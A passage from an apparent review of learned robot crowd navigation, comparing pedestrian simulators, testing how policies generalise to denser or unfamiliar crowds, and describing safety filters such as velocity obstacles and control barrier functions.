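SA-CADRL was the fastest method but hit people in 14 scenes. It had trained among agents that always did their share of the avoiding, and nobody in these scenes did. Its network also takes in only the three nearest people, and the scenes had dozens, so the missing reciprocity may not be the only cause of the collisions. The social force model was both safe and quick, though it moved without the turning limits of a real wheeled robot.

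None of these robots had trained on the recordings, so the results show how existing methods perform among replayed people, not whether replay is good for training. The 33 scenes would provide at most 33 minutes of walking to train on, compared with about 28 hours for SARL. *SocNavBench* can generate more episodes by drawing new starts and goals for the robot, but the robot would keep meeting the same people on the same paths and might memorize those paths. Replay also shares the drawbacks of the invisible setting.

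### Richer rules and richer rooms

Simulators can keep rule-based pedestrians but make them more varied. In *SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), each person follows either ORCA or the social force model, and the simulator can pick the model at random for each person. Groups form and break up, and people talk to one another or look at a laptop. A setting limits each person's field of view, so someone facing away from the robot does not react to it.

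If simulated pedestrians have a limited field of view, a robot could learn to check whether someone will give way. In *SocNavGym*, the robot can be given information about whether it is in each person's field of view, so a policy could learn to go ahead when a person can see it and hang back when they can't. It couldn't learn this from pedestrians who are inattentive at random, because they give no visible sign of it.

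Kapoor and colleagues trained a value network with each of two rewards, one handwritten and one that includes a score from a network trained on people's opinions of robot behaviour. They report that the reward based on opinions led to more socially compliant behaviour. Because the experiment compared rewards, it gives no evidence that training with the varied pedestrians produced a better robot than training with ORCA pedestrians would have.

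*HuNavSim* (2023) similarly adds a set of individual behaviours to a general model of human navigation. It works with existing robot simulators and is intended to help develop and evaluate navigation systems. Even if varied simulated people make no difference in training, they are useful for evaluation because they can show when a robot copes with only one kind of person.

Other researchers have made the rooms more realistic instead of the people. *CrowdSim++* (Rosano, Leocata and colleagues, 2025) extends the CrowdNav simulator with walls, rectangular obstacles, floor plans of real buildings and a laser scanner. The people still follow ORCA, and the robot is still invisible to them. The table compares SARL's results after different kinds of training, over 500 test runs with five people and one obstacle in a 10 m square.

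| Obstacles in training | Robot's input | Success, % | Collisions, % | Timeouts, % | Time within 0.2 m of a person, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People only | 47.3 | 43.1 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| 0 | People and laser | 56.9 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | People and laser | 69.3 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | People and laser | 75.0 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

Training among three obstacles raised the success rate by 18 points over training on an empty floor with the same sensors. But the robot spent four times as much of its time uncomfortably close to people. The table combines collisions with people and obstacles, so it isn't clear how much safer the robot became for people.

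In an apparently contradictory result from Van Der Meer and colleagues, a SARL policy trained without obstacles succeeded in every run among three static obstacles. Their obstacles were round, so SARL could probably treat them as people standing still. The obstacles in *CrowdSim++* are rectangles with sides of 3 to 6 m, which a robot that senses only people can't detect.

The results of Rosano and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that training among moving people is essential. They trained a laser-only version of CADRL with and without people. With three obstacles in training, adding people raised its success rate from 56.4% to 60.3% and cut timeouts from 24.6% to 9.5%, but collisions rose from 19.0% to 30.2%. Training among people simulated with ORCA seems to have made this robot bolder, even though they never made way for it.

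SARL succeeded in 84%, 77% and 66% of runs on three real floor plans, listed from easiest to hardest. Each policy was trained and tested on the same plan, and none was compared with a policy trained in a simpler room. *CrowdSim++* provides decent evidence that realistic layouts help, but none that realistic pedestrians do, because ORCA steered the pedestrians in every comparison.

### Pedestrians learned from recordings

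A learned pedestrian model is meant to combine the realism of recordings with the ability to react. A neural network is trained on recorded trajectories and then generates new ones for each simulated scene. SocialGAIL (2024), for example, uses generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network generates movements and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network is trained to produce movements that the second can't distinguish from real ones.

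*NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians with two learned models, one that generates a path and one that moves the body along it. The first is a diffusion model, trained to recover recorded paths from copies with random noise added. It generates a path for the next five seconds by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, based on the person's recent movement, the movement of people nearby and a map of the room. The second model moves the 24 joints of a simulated body to follow that path, and is rewarded for moving like the people in a library of motion recordings.

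Physically simulated pedestrians have to shift and turn their bodies to change direction, so a camera might pick up the change slightly earlier than it would with animated pedestrians, whose shoulders may not show where they are about to go. Xia and colleagues gave their robot's policy an estimate of each person's body orientation, but they didn't measure how much it helped.

One study compared a diffusion model with the social force model in 8 scenes with 3 to 15 people, using the same body controller for both.

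| Source of the paths | Success, % | Falls, % | Collisions with walls or objects, % | Collisions between people, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 74.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 17.2 |
| Diffusion model | 88.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

The success rate in this table measures how often the simulated pedestrians, not the robot, reached their destinations. The diffusion model's paths were clearly easier for a simulated body to follow. Real pedestrians rarely fall or bump into one another, so this is some evidence of realism, although a 7.8% collision rate is still far higher than in a real lobby. The bodies also showed about 90% of the typical poses in the motion library, compared with about a third for the simulator's built-in animated people.

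None of these figures shows that training with these pedestrians produces a better robot. Xia and colleagues trained a policy in *NavIsaacLab* and ran it on a real robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby without further tuning. They didn't train a second policy among ORCA or social-force pedestrians for comparison, so the runs can't show what effect the learned pedestrians had.

Learned pedestrians are also limited by their training data. If the recordings contain only people, a learned model can add the reactions that replaying recordings leaves out, but its pedestrians will react to the robot only as they would to another person. They won't stop to film it or step far back from it.

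### When a lifelike partner trains a worse robot

The argument for realism assumes that a model that behaves more like a human is also better to train with. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested this assumption in two other tasks. In one, a car drove among other cars on a simulated motorway, and in the other, a simulated robot hand took an object from a human hand.

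They built eight models of human drivers and six of people handing over an object. Some followed rules, some were neural networks trained on human recordings, and two of the driver models accelerated at random. They trained three robot policies with each model, then tested every policy with every type of model, refitted to recordings not used in training. A policy's overall score was its average reward across these tests.

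Jiang and colleagues then asked whether the usual measures of likeness to human data would have picked the best model to train with. They scored each measure by its regret:

regret = (best score − score of the policy trained with the model the measure picked) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best model for training, and 1 means it picked the worst. For example, if the best policy scored 30, the worst scored 10 and the measure's choice led to a policy that scored 25, the regret would be 0.25. The table gives some of the results.

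| Measure of likeness to human data | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Match of speeds | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Match of accelerations | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average match over all the hand-picked features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance between compressed trajectories | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Selecting models by their average match on hand-picked features, such as speed and spacing, gave the best model in driving and the worst in handover. Some other measures did well in handover and badly in driving. No measure did well in both tasks with every way of representing the trajectories.

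In driving, the model with the best average match was a plain neural network whose speeds, accelerations and gaps were statistically the closest to the recordings. But its cars had a crash rate of 63%, and 75% drove off the road. In handover, the model with the best average match also had movements that looked among the most human, but the robot trained with it had the lowest score of the six.

Training a policy with the same behavior model it would later be tested with wasn't always best either. In a test among cars steered by IDM, a standard car-following rule, the policy trained with IDM cars earned an average reward of 26.9, while policies trained with five of the other driver models all earned more.

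Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may work like adversarial training and teach the robot to handle trouble. But the difficulty needs some structure. The two random driver models crashed even more often, at rates of 91% and 98%, and the policies trained with them did poorly.

### Does this carry over to crowds?

The overall scores in this study favour policies that can cope with erratic drivers, because each type of driver counts equally in the average and five of the eight crash often. A robot trained among bad drivers therefore has an advantage that it wouldn't have on a motorway where almost everyone drives sensibly. The IDM result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the average, although it concerns only one type of driver.

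The crowd results of Van Der Meer and colleagues show a similar pattern. The policy trained with the headed model took quicker routes than the one trained with the plain social force model, even in a plain social force test crowd. The headed model is more realistic, but the policy trained with the plain model kept more distance from pedestrians. The distance each policy kept fits the difficulty of its training crowd better than the crowd's realism. The plain social force crowd was the hardest for the crude robots, while the ORCA crowd was the easiest and produced the policy that kept the least distance. The different demonstrations could also explain this pattern, so the difficulty explanation is plausible but not established.

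Crowds also differ from both tasks that Jiang and colleagues studied. Cars keep to lanes, and a handover involves one partner who wants the robot to succeed. In a crowd, dozens of pedestrians may stop, sidestep, turn round or ignore the robot at once. Since the best measure in one task was the worst in the other, the results don't show which measure would work for crowds. They do suggest that a crowd model's likeness to recordings is, on its own, weak evidence that it will train a good robot.

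Likeness to recorded human behavior is still useful for ruling out bad models, since the random drivers made poor training partners. It would be a better guide if it measured how people behave around a robot, which recordings of people among other people don't show. A simulator could reproduce every lane and bottleneck in the ETH and UCY recordings and still wrongly predict whether a person will step aside for a knee-high robot.

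## Do the policies still work in crowds unlike those they were trained in?

A working robot will meet crowds unlike the simulated ones it was trained in. They may be busier, move in other directions or include families walking side by side. Researchers study this by training a policy in one simulated crowd and testing it in another. The success rate usually falls, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more, although part of the drop is often because the second crowd is harder for any robot.

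### How dense is a dense crowd?

Papers use the word "dense" for very different crowds. The simplest measure of density is the number of people divided by the floor area. The last column of the table shows the average number of people within 1 m of the robot if everyone is evenly spread out, which is the density multiplied by the area of a circle of 1 m radius.

| Test crowd | People per m² | People within 1 m |
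|---|---|---|
| 5 people, circle of 4 m radius | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 20 people, 12 m square | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 20 people, circle of 6 m radius | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 10 people, circle of 4 m radius | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 16 people, 3 m square | 1.78 | 5.6 |
| 21 people, 3 m square | 2.33 | 7.3 |

The real crowds that Mavrogiannis and colleagues list had average densities of 0.31 to 0.40. Most tests are sparser than this, but the 3 m square is far denser.

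Average density understates how crowded a circle crossing gets, because everyone heads for the middle at once. If all five people are within 1.5 m of the centre, the density there is 0.7 people per square metre, seven times the average. In the 12 m square, people walk to random goals, so they bunch up less.

Body size also affects how crowded a space is. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues trained with agents of 0.2 to 0.8 m radius. Sixteen such agents cover about 22% of an 8 m square, although the density is only 0.25 per square metre. Five people of 0.3 m radius cover 3% of the standard circle. At 2.33 people per square metre, people of that size would cover two thirds of the floor and leave hardly any gaps for a robot, so the simulated people in the 3 m square were presumably smaller.

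### More people than in training

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* has the clearest test of crowd size. It trains Liu and colleagues' 2022 attention-graph network separately in two crowds and tests each version in both. One crowd had 5 people on a circle of 4 m radius, and the other had 20 on a circle of 6 m radius. The researchers also trained versions with an extra penalty for abrupt changes in the curvature of the robot's path. Success rates are averages over ten sets of 500 test cases.

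| Method | Tested with 5 people, % | Tested with 20 people, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 5 people | 92.9 | 68.0 |
| Trained with 20 people | 96.3 | 87.0 |
| Trained with 5, curvature penalty | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| Trained with 20, curvature penalty | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| ORCA robot, no training | 95.7 | 74.4 |

The policy trained with 5 people lost 25 points in the larger crowd, where it did worse than ORCA. A policy trained in that crowd reached 87.0%, so roughly 6 of the 25 points were lost because the larger crowd is harder, and the other 19 because it was unfamiliar. Training with 20 people also gave better results with 5, probably because a large crowd has many moments when only a few people are near. But training in crowds doesn't always prepare agents for emptier space. The agents that Hosseini Semnani and colleagues never trained alone wandered about when nobody was near.

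When a policy fails more often in a harder crowd, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is the harder task or the unfamiliar conditions without comparing it with a policy trained in that crowd. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues trained with up to 10 agents and tested with up to 16. Their policy failed in 10% of cases with 9 agents, 22% with 10, 46% with 12 and 60% with 14. Failures were already rising steeply within the training range, so at least part of the increase comes from the task getting harder.

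Average travel time can understate how much worse a policy does in a denser crowd. Zhou and Garcke also tested their policies with 10 and 15 people walking, two and three times as many as in training. When the number of walkers tripled, SARL's average time for successful trips rose only from 10.6 s to 12.3 s, but the share of time it spent too close to people rose elevenfold. Its travel time with penalties for collisions and discomfort rose from 10.9 s to 17.8 s. For their own policy, which adds memory of each person's path, the penalized time rose from 11.5 s to 14.1 s.

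### Up to 21 people in a 3 m square

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, from March 2026, covers crowds about ten times as dense as those in the usual tests. Its example is a hospital corridor, which can reach 2 people per square metre during a shift change. The researchers trained a policy called PSS-Social with a random 11 to 16 people in a 3 m square, and tested it with 11 to 21.

The policy's input has a fixed length. It starts with the robot's own position, velocity and goal, followed by a row of slots for the nearest people, sorted by distance. Each slot holds one person's position and velocity relative to the robot, but slots beyond a fixed cap always hold a constant that stands for "far away". The input ends with a short summary of the whole crowd, including how many people are within each of several distances and how they are moving on average.

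The reward adds potential-based shaping to the ordinary rewards and collision penalties. The potential is

Φ = −w_g · (distance to goal) − η · (w_I · C_I + w_P · C_P)

C_I sums the penalties for people in the robot's intimate zone and C_P sums those for people in the wider personal zone, following Hall's proxemics. The w's are weights. The factor η shrinks as more people come near. Without it, a step that brings the robot closer to seven people could incur seven times the penalty of a step towards one, while the reward for progress stayed the same, and the robot might learn to stand still.

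The table gives the safe success rate, which is the share of 500 runs at each crowd size in which the robot reached the goal without touching anyone. Unlike in most tests, a collision doesn't end the run. All the learned policies had the same random crowd sizes and PPO procedure in training, and the ORCA robot had everyone's exact position and velocity.

| People | PSS-Social, % | LSTM policy, % | DS-RNN, % | SARL, % | ORCA, % |
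|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 95.2 |
| 15 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 34.0 | 92.8 |
| 17 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 87.8 |
| 19 | 93.6 | 80.8 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 83.6 |
| 21 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 74.8 |

PSS-Social was stationary less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 98% of runs at every crowd size. With 21 people, it led SARL and DS-RNN by more than 70 points, but this is weak evidence about generalisation because both already failed in most runs with 11 people, well inside their training range. They seem not to have learned the task. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* attributes their failures to attention that spreads too thinly over large crowds, but the comparison can't confirm this because SARL and PSS-Social also differ in their inputs and rewards.

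A fairer comparison is with the same network and inputs trained without shaping. That version had a safe success rate of 95.6% with 15 people and 79.6% with 21, so shaping added about 7 points in the densest crowd but made no difference in crowds like those used in training. With 21 people, shaping without the η factor reached 80.4%, which suggests that scaling by η accounts for most of the gain.

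The robot's trips are also short, averaging about 1.6 m between two random points in a 3 m square, compared with 8 m in the standard circle crossing. The largest test crowd had only 31% more people than the largest training crowd, and PSS-Social dropped 7 points when the crowd grew from 19 to 21 people. These results are good evidence that a policy can cope with somewhat denser crowds than it trained in, but not that it could cross a packed lobby.

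### Different walkers and different layouts

Crowds can differ in how people move as well as in how many there are. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained policies among 20 ORCA pedestrians who ignored the robot in a 12 m square. They then tested the policies with three separate changes to the crowd: letting 20% of people walk at up to 2 m/s, replacing ORCA with the social force model, and having people walk in tight groups. The table gives success rates over 1,250 test cases, averaged over three training runs for the learned policies.

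| Method | Training crowd, % | Rushing people, % | Social force, % | Groups, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA robot | 67.8 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| 2022 attention-graph policy | 86.1 | 73.2 | 92.5 | 81.8 |
| Their network, plain | 92.7 | 74.2 | 95.7 | 71.1 |
| With uncertainty as an input | 94.1 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 83.1 |
| With uncertainty and a limit | 96.9 | 87.2 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

The social force crowd was easier than the training crowd for every method in the table, so an unfamiliar crowd is not always harder. Yao and colleagues show that their ORCA pedestrians turned more sharply and came closer to one another.

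The methods in the last two rows track how wrong the forecasts are by keeping an error radius for each person. The radius grows when the person turns up outside it and shrinks when they don't. With an adjustment rate of 0.1, a miss adds 9 cm and a hit subtracts 1 cm, so the radius settles where about nine forecasts in ten fall inside it. If a person suddenly starts to run, the circle around them soon becomes large. In the last row, training also keeps the robot's total intrusion into these circles and into a zone around each person within a set limit.

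The limit helped most in unfamiliar crowds, but it slowed the robot down. In the training crowd, the average successful trip took 17.5 s with the limit and 12.9 s with the plain network. With the loosest limit, the policy took 13.0 s and succeeded in 93.8% of runs, about one point more than the plain network. Most of the advantage in the familiar crowd thus seems to come from slower, longer routes. In the group test, the robot's path averaged about 30 m, although the square's diagonal is 17 m. Some of the gain may come from leaving the square, as robots did in Liu and colleagues' 2022 simulator.

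Yao and colleagues also trained their full method among people who reacted to the robot and compared it with the version trained among people who ignored the robot.

| Training crowd | Tested among people who ignore the robot, % | Tested among people who react, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the robot | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Reacted to the robot | 50.5 | 99.1 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a policy trained among people who always yield learns to depend on their yielding. The policy trained among people who reacted to it collided in almost half of its runs when nobody made way. The other policy performed no worse among people who reacted, though it may have been slower than necessary.

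Changes of layout have been less damaging when the new rooms reuse parts seen in training. Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained in a few simple layouts generalised to more complex ones built from the same elements. CALF's results fit this. Its training included corridors, a bottleneck and an intersection, and its unseen tests included an S-shaped corridor and three rooms joined by two doorways. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* also reports that a CALF policy trained with a different algorithm, TQC, succeeded in over 90% of runs at a top speed of 0.2 m/s and under 80% at 2 m/s, although training had covered both speeds.

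Policies have more difficulty with arrangements of people unlike any in training. Zhou and Garcke placed five standing people in a concave shape, which can trap a robot that heads straight for its goal. SARL's travel time with penalties was 13.2 s there, compared with 12.2 s when the same number of people stood apart.

### What counts as cutting through a group?

A robot that squeezes between two friends breaks a social rule even if it touches neither of them. *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (Katyal, Gao and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of a commercial area where up to 70% of pedestrians walked in groups. The paper defines a group's space as the convex hull of its members' positions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. For two people, this is the line between them.

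The reward subtracts 0.25 at each step for every group whose hull is within 0.6 m of the robot's centre. This matters along the sides of the hull and inside it, but adds little at the corners, where being within 0.6 m of a member's centre is already a collision. The robot can only pass between two people without touching them if their centres are at least 1.2 m apart, so the penalty mainly teaches it not to pass through gaps of that width or more between group members. The simulator supplies group membership during training, but afterwards the policy has to infer groups from how people move.

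The table compares the policy with SARL in 250 circle crossings for each crowd.

| Crowd | Policy | Successes | Group intersections | Mean time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people in one group | SARL | 237 | 143 | 8.24 |
| 5 people in one group | Group-aware | 236 | 15 | 8.92 |
| 10 people in about five groups | SARL | 239 | 258 | 8.72 |
| 10 people in about five groups | Group-aware | 241 | 20 | 10.21 |

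The group-aware policy cut through groups about 90% less often than SARL, but took 0.7 to 1.5 seconds longer per trip. SARL's reward doesn't account for groups, so the difference mostly shows that the new penalty worked. The comparison doesn't test generalisation, because the group-aware policy had trained with groups. Katyal and colleagues acknowledge that respecting a group may be impossible in a narrow corridor, but their fixed penalty gives the robot no way to tell when an exception is reasonable.

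The group test by Yao and colleagues measured collisions instead. The 2022 attention-graph policy averaged 81.8%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between training runs. Policies from different runs can therefore look equally good in the training crowd but behave very differently among groups.

### Why the policies break

The first cause is an input outside the range the network saw in training. Many training procedures rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If an input slot for a person held the same "far away" constant throughout training, its standard deviation is almost zero, so a real person in that slot produces a very large number. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* tested this by removing the cap that keeps the extra slots empty. This changed nothing with 15 people, but safe success fell from 94.0% to 25.4% with 17 people and from 86.4%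 to 2.0% with 21. With the cap but without sorting people by distance, success was only 39.0% even with 11 people, because a slot could hold a near person at one moment and a distant one the next.

The distance to the goal can also fall outside the training range. Yao and colleagues warn that their policy may perform worse when the goal is more than 12 m away, so on longer trips they give it a nearer target that moves ahead of the robot.

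A cap on neighbours also has a drawback, because the robot can't respond to the people left out. The effect can be small, since GA3C-CADRL did about as well with its three nearest neighbours as with everyone. In the 3 m square, the people left out are the farthest away, and the crowd summary still includes them. A cap is probably harmless if it covers everyone who could reach the robot within the next second or two.

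Longer trips can cause trouble for value networks. At a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a goal 14 seconds away is worth about half as much as one 8 seconds away. Over a quarter-second step, the difference in value between driving straight on and standing still shrinks from 0.011 to 0.006. Errors in the network's estimates can then more easily change which move the robot chooses, and the fixed comfort penalty weighs almost twice as heavily against progress. A robot in a larger room might therefore hesitate more, even if the crowd is no denser. This is a calculation, and no test here isolates the effect.

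Sometimes the robot has no safe move left. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the 2022 policy heads straight for its goal while people gradually surround it, until a collision is almost inevitable. Their own policy leaves the crowd at the start of the same episode. Reacting better at the last moment can't fix such a case, because the mistake came many steps earlier.

### Does training in varied crowds help?

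In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) tested two ways of varying the training. One mixed ORCA and social force pedestrians. The other was a curriculum, which moves from easier to harder situations, with 5,000 episodes in the standard circle crossing followed by 5,000 in a square crossing where some people stop and become obstacles. All training crowds had a density of 0.1. The tests used larger rooms at the same density and rooms of the same size at 0.2, with both kinds of pedestrian. The table gives success rates over 200 runs.

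| Training | SARL, % | CADRL, % | LSTM policy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circle, ORCA only | 83 | 73 | 56 |
| Mixed pedestrians | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Curriculum | 80 | 77 | 25 |
| Both | 95 | 74 | 49 |

Only SARL with both changes improved clearly, with collisions falling from 17% to 4%. The curriculum alone cut SARL's collisions to 7% but raised its timeouts from none to 13%. Sigal and colleagues conclude that CADRL and the LSTM policy lack the capacity to benefit from varied training. That is plausible for CADRL, which judges one neighbour at a time. The LSTM policy's fall to 25% could also be due to a bad training run, since training runs differed widely in the group test. Unlike the standard policy, the policy with both changes had already trained with the square crossings and social force pedestrians included in the test, so only the crowds' size and density were new to it.

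In one scene, the standard SARL gave high values to driving at full speed into a dense part of the crowd and hit someone three seconds later. The SARL trained with both changes spread its values more evenly across actions and headed for an area that was about to clear. If this is typical, varied training helps partly by making the network less confident in situations that were rare in training.

There is better evidence that curricula speed up training. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues found that, across three training runs, policies trained by adding agents in stages earned a higher reward in less time than policies trained from scratch. CALF's curriculum adds layouts and longer trips as the success rate rises, and never goes back to easier ones when the rate drops.

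Varying the number of people during training is a sensible default, but it isn't enough on its own. All the learned policies in the 3 m square were trained with random crowd sizes, yet their safe success with 21 people ranged from 9.8% to 86.4%. Without the neighbour cap, performance collapsed at 17 people, one more than the maximum in training.

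## Can a safety filter or a planner correct a learned policy?

If a policy never collides in 500 simulated runs, we can conclude only that collisions are rare in that simulated crowd. The reward penalizes collisions during training, but nothing in the trained network rules them out. The network turns any input into a move, even an input unlike those in training. This is how one extra person in the 3 m square could ruin the performance of a policy without a neighbour cap. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, describe this kind of safety as only empirical and note that it can degrade in denser crowds or among people who behave in new ways.

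Several groups therefore combine the policy with an explicit model of how the robot and the people move. The model can take over in certain situations, correct the policy's moves, plan a path to a subgoal that the policy picks, or limit what the policy may do during training. All of these methods rely on predicting what people will do next, and most of their failures come from errors in that prediction.

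### Switching between controllers

Fan and colleagues put a rule around their laser-scan policy that picks one of three controllers ten times a second. If nothing is within 0.8 m, or the goal is nearer than the nearest surface, a simple feedback controller drives the robot straight to its goal. If something is within 0.1 m, a cautious controller takes over. In between, the learned policy drives. (The paper lists the two distances the other way round, but then the learned policy would never drive on its own, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

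Suppose the robot is moving at 0.9 m/s and the scanner measures 0.08 m to a chair leg. The cautious controller commands a stop because the robot is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Once the robot has slowed to that speed, the controller divides every laser distance by 1.25, feeds the results to the same learned network and caps the speed at 0.5 m/s. At low speed, the cautious controller is therefore the learned policy with altered inputs and a speed cap, and it has no safety guarantee either.

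In circle crossings with up to 15 robots, every robot reached its goal with or without controller switching. With 20 robots, switching raised the success rate from 98.3% to 100% and cut the extra time from 0.78 s to 0.70 s. With 50 robots in a 7 m square, the combination collided much less than the policy alone but got stuck slightly more often, because the cautious controller holds the robot back where the policy would have kept driving. The other agents were all robots using the same method, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform around people.

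Hosseini Semnani and colleagues used switching mainly to free stuck agents. They combined GA3C-CADRL-NSL, their version of GA3C-CADRL with a progress reward, with a force-based planner that pulls the agent towards its goal and pushes it away from neighbours. At each step, the force-based planner chooses the move if the agent has no neighbours, is about to touch another agent, or has stayed in the same place for 20 steps. Otherwise the learned policy chooses it. The table gives the percentage of 50 test cases in an 8 m square that failed, with collisions and stuck agents in brackets.

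| Agents | Hybrid, % | Learned policy alone, % | Force-based planner alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 (0 / 0) | 4 (0 / 4) | 0 (0 / 0) |
| 8 | 0 (0 / 0) | 4 (0 / 4) | 8 (6 / 2) |
| 10 | 2 (2 / 0) | 22 (0 / 22) | 4 (4 / 0) |
| 12 | 12 (8 / 4) | 46 (2 / 44) | 18 (12 / 6) |
| 14 | 28 (22 / 6) | 60 (2 / 58) | 36 (22 / 14) |
| 16 | 38 (24 / 14) | 84 (4 / 80) | 46 (18 / 28) |

The hybrid failed far less often than the learned policy but collided more, in 24% of cases with 16 agents compared with 4%. When the learned policy fails, it mostly gets stuck, and the planner that frees stuck agents leads some of them to collide. For a robot among people, that may be a bad trade. With 16 agents, the hybrid beat the force-based planner by only four cases in 50, which could be chance. It was also much faster, with up to 75% less extra time.

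The emergency switch probably contributed little, because under the paper's formula an agent that prefers to move at 1 m/s hands over control only when the gap is about 6 mm, and it covers 10 cm in a single step.

### Correcting each move

With a safety filter, the policy still chooses each move, but the filter checks it before the robot makes it. *NavRL* (2024), a system for flying robots, checks moves using velocity obstacles. The velocity obstacle of a person is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision within a fixed time if the person kept their present velocity. The robot uses the policy's velocity unchanged if it lies outside every such set; otherwise, the filter corrects it. *NavRL++* (2026) uses the smallest correction that reaches the edge of the set.

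In the crossing from CADRL's worked example, the robot heads for its goal at 1 m/s while a person 1.5 m ahead and 1 m to the right walks across its path at the same speed. They would touch after about 0.9 seconds. The smallest correction is 0.2 m/s, which slows the robot to 0.85 m/s and turns it 8° to the right, so that it just clears the person from behind. (*NavRL* also adds a margin to the sizes of the robot and the obstacle.)

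Suppose the policy has learned that people in this position slow down, and the person does slow, to 0.2 m/s. The robot would have missed them by 9 cm if it had gone straight on. The corrected move puts it on course to hit them about a second and a half later. The filter has replaced a good move with a worse one, though it recalculates many times before the collision and can correct the error.

An ORCA filter instead relies on reciprocity, so in the same crossing it would make only half of the correction and leave the rest to the person. Li, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Reciprocal Collision Avoidance for General Nonlinear Agents using Reinforcement Learning*, applied one to simulated cars. They first trained a network of only 450 parameters for 20 minutes on encounters between two cars. In a crowd, the network proposes a move for each neighbour, and the method averages these moves, giving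 more weight to neighbours that are near or approaching. The filter then picks the ORCA-permitted steering and acceleration closest to that average.

In one run with 24 cars, the average would have steered a car forward and left into another, and the filter changed this to braking and a right turn. Li and colleagues show up to 42 cars crossing a circle without a collision, but they give no success rates, and every car used the same method. The guarantee holds only if the others do their half of the avoiding, so it doesn't cover people who do less. This is also why ORCA robots fail among people who ignore them. The guarantee also assumes that the next velocity is an exactly linear function of the controls, which isn't true for a car, though Li and colleagues suggest that a slightly larger safety radius can cover this error.

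The filter can itself be a trained network. *REASAN* (2025) trains a shield for legged robots that turns any velocity command into a safer one, using 180 laser distances. In training, moving obstacles head for the robot's position at random speeds. This should prepare the shield for someone walking straight at the robot, but a learned shield has no more of a safety guarantee than a learned policy. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) trains a network to estimate velocity obstacles from raw sensor data. Because these estimates may be biased, the policy receives them as an input and is rewarded for respecting them, instead of having them imposed as hard corrections.

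### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number h that is zero or more when the robot is safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The limit tightens as h gets smaller. At the fastest rate allowed, h shrinks by the same proportion every second, so it approaches zero without passing it. A robot that starts safe and always obeys the limit therefore stays safe.

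Suppose the robot must keep 0.5 m from a person who is 1.5 m away. Then h is the remaining 1.0 m, and if α is 1 per second, the gap may shrink at no more than 1.0 m/s. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s now and at 0.5 m/s once they are 1 m apart. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the gap shrinks too fast even when the robot stands still, so the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, it has no permitted move. Most people would step sideways, but that wouldn't satisfy the rule because at first it doesn't slow the closing of the gap.

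At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the move closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the limit for everyone nearby and stays within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. If no such move exists, the guarantee no longer holds. *Can I join you?* (2026), which uses such a filter on humanoid robots joining a group, calls it "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

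To allow for uncertainty, Wang and colleagues forecast each person's motion as a mixture of bell curves, which can cover several things the person might do. They require the limit to hold on average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. If the person in the example has an expected speed of 1.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.73 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s to cover the worst 10%.

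A fixed level of caution is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues argue that a cautious setting can leave no permitted move in a dense crowd, while a bold one reduces safety. They also argue that adding a filter to a finished policy can make the robot overcautious, because the policy never learned to work with it. In their design, the network outputs the move, the level of risk and the safety margin together, and is trained through the filter, so it learns how the filter will change its moves. The filter then guarantees safety only with a certain probability, and only if people move as the mixture model predicts.

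### Letting the policy choose subgoals

Model-predictive control plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and plans again. It can treat collision avoidance and the robot's physical limits as hard constraints, but it looks only a few seconds ahead. If it aims straight for a distant goal, it can drive the robot into a crowd it should have gone round. In *Where to go next*, Brito, Everett and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to make up for this short horizon.

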